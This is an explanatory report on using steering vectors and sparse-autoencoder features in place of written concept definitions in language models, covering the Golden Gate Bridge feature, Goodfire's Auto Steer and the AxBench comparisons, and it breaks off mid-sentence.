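# Sparse-autoencoder features and steering vectors as compact stand-ins for written definitions in language models

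## Concepts, definitions and directions in a language model

A large language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. People who want the model to apply a concept, such as a topic like baseball, a tone of voice or a teaching technique, usually explain it in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Researchers have also found shorter ways to specify a concept. They can add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it writes. They can switch on a feature, which is one entry in a dictionary that a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned from the model's internal states. They can also train one new token to stand in for a whole written explanation.

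All of these are handles, short stand-ins meant to call up a concept without its definition. An ordinary word is also a handle, and the word "baseball" works well for its concept. This report focuses on concepts that no single word captures, and on whether a handle for such a concept reliably does what the definition does and keeps its meaning when the surrounding text changes. How a model represents concepts helps explain why this is uncertain.

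### From text to activations

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) describes how a language model predicts text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each a number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into an embedding, a list of numbers (often more than a thousand) whose values are learned in training, and the model adds information about the token's position. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it based on the surrounding tokens. A final step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects one, such as "sleeps", and feeds it back in as input.

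A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers speak of directions and angles inside a model.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection (a set of weighted sums) and writes to it by adding its own result. Whatever enters the stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes steering possible, since a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the model reaches the later layers in the same way as the model's own output. The stream also has no special axes. One could rotate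 the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along a single coordinate.

Tokens influence one another through attention. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head moves information from the stream of some tokens to the stream of another. For the token at position i, the head computes a weight A_ij for each token j that it can draw on, extracts a value from each of those tokens' activations, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

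output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · h_j

Here h_j is the activation of token j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. The weights A_ij come from comparing token i's activation with token j's. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

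Suppose, then, that a prompt opens with a paragraph defining Socratic questioning and goes on to ask for help with fractions. By the time the model writes the twentieth word of its answer, the tokens of the definition have activations at every layer, and the heads at the twentieth word can draw on all of them. They do so afresh for each new word, with weights that depend on what the answer has come to. A definition in the prompt is therefore a store of material from which the model takes different parts at different moments. A steering vector in its simplest form is the same push at every token, whatever is going on there. (The 2021 work reverse-engineered only attention-only models with at most two layers, so it does not identify which heads in a large model would carry a definition.)

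In many experiments, the "definition" contains little detail. Jørgensen and Hansen follow a procedure in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, writes an instruction to bring a topic such as baseball into every response. This instruction comes before the task. Results from such prompts are much more relevant to topics than to concepts that take a paragraph to explain.

### Concepts as directions

The idea behind steering is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. It goes back to word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general form. Each feature of the input has its own direction W_i, and when several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation is

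x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + …

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to a panel of sliders, one per direction, which the model adjusts for each input. The 2022 paper argues that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation consists of linear functions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

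How much of the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on how it is stated. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that its meaning varied between papers. The strong version holds that networks represent all features as directions, and known counterexamples contradict it. The weak version holds only that they represent some features this way, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The choice of feature alone can change the result. Researchers trained linear probes (weighted sums of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict a property) on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes identified whether a disc was black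 or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it was "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

The survey also separates two easily confused claims: that a concept can be read from the activations, and that the model uses it when producing output. A handle requires the model to use the concept. A probe can show only that the concept is readable, so establishing use takes an intervention, in which one changes the activation and looks for the corresponding change in the text.

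### Building a steering vector

The simplest recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. One collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, and v holds what differs. To steer, one adds v to each activation while the model writes, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength:

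h′ = h + αv

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers. Texts with the concept average (1, 3, 1) and texts without it average (1, 1, 1), so the difference is v = (0, 2, 0). Now suppose a token has activation h = (2, 1, 0). Steering at strength α = 1 gives (2, 3, 0). This raises the second coordinate to the level typical of texts with the concept and leaves the other two, which may carry the subject or grammar of the sentence, unchanged. Steering in the same direction at α = 3 gives (2, 7, 0), where the second coordinate is far above either average. The later layers were trained on ordinary activations and may not handle this one sensibly, so much of the practical difficulty of steering is in choosing α.

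Two details matter when comparing published strengths and vectors. The first is scaling. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting, rescales v to unit length, so α alone sets the size of the push. In the toy case, v becomes (0, 1, 0), and the same two interventions have strengths 2 and 6. The second detail is what goes into the averages. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were plain responses from the model to be steered. The two halves therefore differ in which model wrote them as well as in the concept. A difference in means does not separate these two differences, so some of GPT-4o-mini's habits could end up in the vector.

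### More concepts than dimensions

A difference in means gives one vector for one concept chosen in advance. Dictionary learning is meant to recover all the directions that a model uses, without labels. It is needed because a model handles more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call the use of these extra directions superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, that is, if few of them are present in any one text.

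They demonstrated this on small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones get packed together. If that carries over to large models, a user's own niche concepts are among the least likely to have clean directions.

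*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed to store m features when at most k are active at once and linear probes must be able to read each one to within a small error. A number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are required. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but roughly quadratically with the number active at once.

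They also show that the direction that writes a feature need not be the one that reads it. To read a feature, a probe only has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' writing directions. Suppose the writing direction is (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has activation (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) recovers cat exactly, 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0, 1) recovers happy. But the cat probe would make a poor steering vector, because adding (1, −1) to the activation would raise the reading for cat by 2 and also lower the reading for happy by 1.

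### Sparse autoencoders, and clamping against adding

A sparse autoencoder has the two jobs built in as separate parts. For an activation h,

encoder: z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The vector z is much longer than h and has one entry per feature. The function σ sets weak responses to zero; in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it lets a value through unchanged if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Each row of W_dec is a direction d_f, the one that feature f writes, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the few features that are on. Training minimises

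‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries of z, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The count has no useful gradient, so in practice people substitute a smoother penalty or use other workarounds. The loss doesn't measure what the features mean, so people or other models label them afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

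There are two ways to use a feature as a handle. One is to treat d_f as a steering vector and add α·d_f to every activation. The other is clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, one encodes h, sets aside the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, replaces z_f by c, decodes, and puts the set-aside part back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, and what remains is

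h′ = h + (c − z_f)·d_f

So clamping also adds the decoder direction, but the amount depends on how active the feature already was. In the three-number model, an SAE might have a feature with decoder direction (0, 1, 0) whose activation equals the second coordinate. At (2, 1, 0), clamping the feature to 3 gives (2, 3, 0), the same result as adding v at strength 1. At another token, where the concept is already present and the activation vector is (2, 3, 0), adding v overshoots to (2, 5, 0), while clamping changes nothing. Clamping to zero removes the concept only where it occurs, whereas subtracting a fixed vector shifts every token's activation away from the concept, even where the concept is absent.

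Where the feature is off, z_f is zero, so clamping it to c is the same as adding c·d_f. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of c from 100 to 575, applying each to every token. If a feature's ordinary activation is small compared with these values, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

### Concepts that take up several dimensions

All of this assumes one direction per concept, which does not hold for some concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle needs two dimensions, and the paper counts it as a single two-dimensional feature if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that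 the models use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. SAEs represent such circles poorly. Two SAE features could span the circle, but both would have to be active nearly all the time, which the sparsity term discourages, so the SAE tends to learn many similar features that each cover a piece of it. Activating one of these features produces only its piece, perhaps a particular day, and there may be no feature for "day of the week".

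Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle represent times in between. Working mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, they found seven separate states with little of substance between them. When they moved an activation around the circle at constant speed at layer 2, early in the network, the output barely changed near each day and changed fast between days. Naming a clock time in the sentence shifted the activation towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while the days are about 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted for a train, whereas a push of the same size off the circle moved the prediction by an hour or two.

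This result suggests that doubling α in h + αv may not double the strength of the concept. The effect may be proportional to α over a useful range for some concepts, but others may behave like a switch, with intermediate values of α giving activations that correspond to nothing the model ordinarily produces. The layer also matters, since the same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response.

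### What a handle has to do

A definition in the prompt sets the standard, and a handle can fall short of it in several ways that call for different experiments.

1. It produces the concept. The experiment is to steer the model on ordinary instructions and have a judge, human or model, rate how well the concept appears in the answers. *AxBench* uses a concept score of 0, 1 or 2. Showing that a vector *detects* the concept in existing text does not count here.

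2. It leaves the rest of the task intact. An answer full of baseball that ignores the question is a failure, and so is one that repeats itself. Wu and colleagues therefore add scores for following the instruction and for fluency and take the harmonic mean of all three, which punishes imbalance: 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero anywhere gives zero. They choose the strength on one half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that a lucky α does not flatter the method.

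3. It works across prompts. Here one needs the same vector on many inputs and the effect on each, because an average can conceal a lot. Braun notes that steering which helps on average is often negligible on particular samples, or even counterproductive.

4. It means what its label says. A label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and that is evidence about reading only. The test is to switch the feature on and see whether the output matches the label. Jørgensen and Hansen add a further reason for doing this: earlier work had found that the apparent meaning of a neuron can change with the dataset used to inspect it.

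5. It can be found again. One trains the SAE a second time from a different random start and looks for the same feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some theoretical ground for hope. If activations really are sparse sums from a fixed dictionary, and the features occur in every combination, then any rival dictionary that is efficient in size and in entries per text must sometimes use at least twice as many entries to describe a text. Real text hardly supplies every combination, though, and nothing obliges training to reach an efficient dictionary, so the question needs actual retraining runs.

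6. It costs less than the definition. A definition takes up tokens in every request, and every later token has to attend to them. A steering vector costs one addition per token, which is why Braun calls it cheap at run time. A fair count also includes what it took to get the handle: labelled examples for a difference in means, the training of a whole dictionary for an SAE feature, a search for the right strength in either case. Whether that pays depends on how long the definition was and how many times somebody will use it.

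## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and commercial feature steering

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The team had already found meaningful features in a one-layer toy model, but it was an open question whether the method would work on a model that the public used. One of the features they found in Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, became the best-known example of a concept that one can switch on from inside a model.

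### Finding the feature

The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million usable ones.

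The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary. To check what it responds to, the team collected roughly 1,000 of its activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each text fitted the label. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included some on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

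It is harder to check whether every text about the bridge activates the feature, because that requires an unbiased sample of such texts. As a basic test, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

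*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label, arguing that most of the texts that activate the feature have nothing to do with the bridge and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Both accounts can be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. The objection matters most for detecting mentions of the bridge, which would produce many false alarms without a high threshold. It matters less for steering, where the experimenter sets the feature to a high value.

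The bridge was also a favourable case. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A person with an unusual concept may therefore find no feature for it, or several that each cover a part. The bridge is famous and its name already works in a prompt to any model, so its feature doesn't save anyone from writing a definition.

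### Clamping and the public demonstration

To test whether the feature could also produce its concept, the team clamped it to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data, at every token in both the user's question and the answer. Claude then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping at this strength is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector, because the amount added is always between nine and ten times that maximum.

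Clamping some features changed how the model worked through a problem as well as what it talked about. One feature was active on many kinds of errors in code. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and clamping it to minus five times made the model ignore a real typo and give the output the corrected program would have produced. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. When it was clamped to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, explaining that the function returns the sum. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such interventions succeed.

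Templeton and colleagues suspect that strengths this far outside the normal range are necessary because a concept ordinarily activates several related features together, whereas steering changes only one. Values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The strength needed for an interesting effect varied by feature, and the team mostly used values between −10 and 10.

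They also compared features with difference-in-means vectors built from very few examples. In two of seven cases the vectors steered about as well as the features, and in the other five only the features had a useful effect. The comparison favours features because the team chose cases where feature steering was already known to work. They acknowledge that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better, and they think features are mainly valuable for revealing useful abstractions that nobody had thought to specify. Wu and colleagues later compared the methods on 500 concepts.

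In the same week as the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of the model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". The feature clearly produced its concept but also put the bridge into answers where it was irrelevant.

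Anthropic stressed that it had not used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) to tell Claude to pretend to be a bridge, and that it had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further). The mechanism is different, but that doesn't show whether it gives better results than a prompt.

### How much steering a model tolerates

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, reports a quantitative test on the same model. The team chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering 57 subjects, and from PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

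Accuracy stayed roughly level between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The team was surprised to find the same limits for all 29 features. The May paper measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the October figures use the same unit, the bridge feature, at ten times its maximum activation, was well outside the range where accuracy stayed level. However, it was not among the 29 features and could have had different limits.

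Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the decline in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They steered a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the model produced several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At strength 12, it left out the nurse and produced a rambling passage about women in elementary teaching.

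Within the safe range, many features did what their labels suggest. Raising the steering strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives at strength 5 lowered the age-bias score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, by 17% without reducing BBQ accuracy.

Other effects were harder to predict. The "Gender bias awareness" feature increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, although a reader of the label might expect gender bias to fall. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, far more than the 3.9% change from a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic attributes such surprises to the labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature rather than its effects. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain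 because the team estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers.

Written instructions had side effects too. To compare prompting with steering, Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each setting out a political position in a few sentences. The abortion prompts moved the share of anti-abortion answers from about 13% to 83%. They also moved the share of anti-immigration answers from about 16% to 51%, although they never mentioned immigration. Stronger wording was not always more effective, since a prompt that "generally" opposed abortion produced more anti-abortion answers than one that opposed it in all circumstances. The comparison was small, and the team did not conclude that either method was better. Even so, a handle's side effects count against it only if they are worse than those of the definition it replaces.

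O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, interpret Anthropic's results as showing that steering reduced bias but made performance worse. They report similar observations from their own concurrent work.

### An Eiffel Tower feature in an open model

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the bridge experiment on it. A researcher in Paris later tried to reproduce the result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. The feature came from a public SAE on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs from many research groups. It was in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

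Finding a usable steering strength was difficult because a strength that worked for one question failed on another. At strength 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure when asked who it was, but steering had no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. At 11, it mentioned the Eiffel Tower in its business ideas but answered the question about its identity with repetitive gibberish. Anything above 20, about four times the feature's maximum, almost always gave gibberish, whereas Claude had stayed coherent at ten times the maximum. The reason for this difference is unknown, but it may be the model's size or the choice of feature.

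The researcher tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts. As in AxBench, a judge model scored the answers on the concept, instruction-following and fluency. At low strengths, the answers never mentioned the tower. In a narrow middle band they began to mention it, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above that band, the text became incoherent and no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or about twice the feature's maximum activation.

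The final test used 400 other prompts and compared steering at this strength with a plain system prompt telling the model to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model scored 1.67 overall and the steered model 0.44. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency.

The harmonic mean of those three averages would be about 1.0. The overall score is much lower because it averages the harmonic means of individual answers. A large share of the steered answers must therefore have scored zero overall because they failed completely on at least one of the three measures, which the separate averages don't show.

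Clamping the feature instead of adding its vector brought the tower into more answers without reducing the other ratings, the reverse of what AxBench had found on Google's Gemma models. Less random sampling and a mild penalty on repeated words improved fluency. The researcher also steered eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, and tuned their strengths with an automatic search. The gain was marginal, though it should have been large if Templeton and colleagues were right that one feature is only part of a concept's normal activity. The eight features may have been largely redundant, or the judge's very noisy scores may have kept the search from finding the best combination.

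### Auto Steer

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, offered feature steering as a commercial product. Its post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) presents steering as a supplement to prompting. Goodfire argues that prompts tend to force binary choices, such as whether to ask for concise answers, while a feature can be set to any strength. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire also says that steering draws on what the model already knows and can't introduce new information, whereas a definition in the prompt can describe something the model has never encountered.

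A customer still had to find the right features and set their strengths. Goodfire's Auto Steer automated both steps. The customer described the desired behaviour in words, and the service returned a short list of features with a value for each, so the customer never had to look at a feature label. According to Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Performance Gap*, the service generated examples with and without the behaviour, used Goodfire's SAE to find features that distinguished the two sets, and then optimised the values of those features.

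Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 14 requests, such as to be funny, concise, empathetic or misleading, and combined each with 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated each response out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour. The control condition had no request, and the prompting condition included the request in the prompt.

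| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, in contrast to the Eiffel Tower result. But it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and its coherence score by about half. The larger model's accuracy fell by 13.5 points and its coherence score by about a fifth.

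The averages combine very different cases. Answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering towards those qualities added little. Steering changed emotional and creative behaviours the most, but these also came with some of the worst losses in accuracy and coherence. When Auto Steer made the 8B model humorous, accuracy fell to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4. Steering it to be educational reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. Steering towards conciseness, Goodfire's example of a quality adjustable by degrees, did comparatively little harm, with accuracy at 60.8%.

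Some of the lost accuracy may reflect broken formatting. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so even a correctly reasoned response got no credit without the marker. They report that markers were mostly missing from incoherent responses, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain much of the loss.

The prompt was also a weak baseline. It contained only a short request and raised the larger model's behaviour score only from 3.09 to 3.11. A paragraph explaining what counts as empathetic, with an example, might have closed the gap with Auto Steer, but the study did not include one.

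A more serious limitation is that the study used only Auto Steer's default strength. The steep losses at high strengths on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the narrow range of usable strengths for the Eiffel Tower, suggest that a lower setting could have preserved more accuracy, perhaps with less of the behaviour. The results therefore describe what customers got without further tuning, and not having to tune was the product's main convenience.

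In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its post saying, without giving a reason, that it had deprecated the SAE demo interface and API through which customers used Auto Steer. The company had earlier published the underlying dictionaries for both Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), so others can still steer with those features.

Claude 3 Sonnet and the two Llama models all date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The 70B model's smaller losses suggest that larger models may tolerate steering better, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Goodfire has since steered a trillion-parameter model in real time by targeting its internal features, in a demonstration on the podcast Latent Space. Scored tests like those on Llama would be needed to tell whether steering at that scale preserves accuracy and coherence. Outside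 researchers can run them on newer open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, for which Neuronpedia already lists SAEs.

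## AxBench: features, vectors and prompts compared on 500 concepts

The Golden Gate Bridge and Eiffel Tower experiments each used one feature, and the Auto Steer study covered 14 behaviours. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare features, vectors and prompts on hundreds of concepts, using the same judge for every method. Written prompts beat SAE features by a wide margin at every layer they tried. Better-trained vectors have since narrowed the gap with prompts, and researchers still disagree about whether the benchmark was fair to SAEs.

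### How the benchmark works

AxBench takes its concepts from the short labels that Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma Scope's SAE features. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these labels. Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. These models have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and both are instruction-tuned, which means Google trained them further to follow requests. The labels include "Biographical information about a person" and the much vaguer "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

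This choice helps SAEs in that every concept already has a feature, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary lacked one for many London boroughs. It also means the concepts are short phrases, few of which would take a paragraph to explain.

GPT-4o-mini's training examples for the other methods cost less than one cent per concept. The 72 answers with the concept and the 72 without it come from different models and respond to different instructions. The instructions for the answers with the concept come from a single genre (text, code or mathematics), while those for the answers without it are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a programming concept, a difference in means will therefore contain a general direction for code as well as the concept itself.

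The steering prompts that GPT-4o-mini writes must get the model to bring in the concept even where it seems out of place, and they may include examples. For "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", GPT-4o-mini wrote about 80 words, including suggestions for answering questions about the weather and work. The prompt contains more than the label but doesn't explain what the concept means.

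With each method, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, using at most 128 tokens per answer. For the steering methods, it does this at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, explains its reasoning before giving each of its three ratings. Wu and colleagues had tried asking for a single rating, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer can still get a 2.

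The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its ratings, each from 0 to 2, for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 therefore score 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33, while three mediocre ratings of 1 score 1.

The scoring rewards a model for putting at least a trace of the concept into every answer while staying roughly on topic. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, steered Gemma with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned that excessive drinking is unhealthy. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. Had it left alcohol out, it would have scored 0. AxBench therefore can't reward a definition for explaining when a concept is useful and when to leave it out.

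### Prompts, features and vectors compared

The table gives the results at layer 20 of both models. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. LoRA trains small matrices that modify the weights' effect, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector that Wu and colleagues devised for the benchmark.

The detection columns come from a separate test, in which each method scores passages on whether they contain the concept. The figure is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To make the test harder, some of the passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense.

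| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.755 | 0.631 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.911 | 0.924 |
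| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.946 | 0.933 |

An answer's steering score is 0 if any of its three ratings is 0. Otherwise it ranges from 1, for three ratings of 1, to 2. An average of 0.191 therefore means that at most 19% of the SAE answers on the 9B model had no zero ratings, compared with at least 54% of the answers for the prompt. On the 2B model, at most 15% of the SAE answers had no zero ratings.

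SAE features sometimes produced their concept in an odd form. Wu and colleagues asked the 9B model to explain natural selection while steering it with the feature for enjoyable experiences. The model called natural selection "a resounding success" and described it as an event with enthusiastic participants. The judge gave the answer 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, a harmonic mean of 1.2. The feature clearly affected the answer, but it made the answer read like a report on a successful event, with much of the biology missing.

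The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any method in the table but is one of the worst at steering. This fits Garg and colleagues' finding that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction for writing it. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues ignored the published SAE labels and used their training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection on the 9B model rose from 0.631 to 0.924, but steering stayed about the same.

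The detection scores may also be high partly because the passages were easy to classify. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.931 and 0.904 on the same test. This classifier and the other methods that learned from the examples could exploit the words GPT-4o-mini tends to use.

Prompting improved most with model size, from 0.731 to 1.075. Vectors' scores depended heavily on the layer. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of the smaller model, close to the prompt's 0.698, but only 0.401 at layer 31 of the larger one. Increasing the steering strength reduced the instruction score for every vector method.

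### Training better vectors

A difference-in-means vector is computed from averages alone, without testing how it affects the output. ReFT-r1 uses the effect on the output in training, and learns a single direction w for both detecting and producing the concept. The reading at each token is max(0, h·w), where h is the token's activation. During training, the method averages the k largest readings in a text, multiplies w by that average and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts w to make answers that express the concept more probable, while a penalty reduces the readings outside the top k. After training, w is used like any other steering vector, by adding αw to the activations.

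Wu and colleagues also trained a vector on the output alone, without the detection task. It scored only 0.001 and 0.024 at layer 20, and they suggested that learning the two tasks together might be the key to steering well. That explanation became doubtful a few months later, when several of the same researchers got 0.568 and 0.788 from vectors trained on the output alone, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Two changes could account for much of the difference. They varied the steering strength during training, and they chose the training settings by steering score, whereas AxBench had chosen them by detection score.

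The main proposal in the later paper is a new training objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without it (y). With the vector added, training tries to increase

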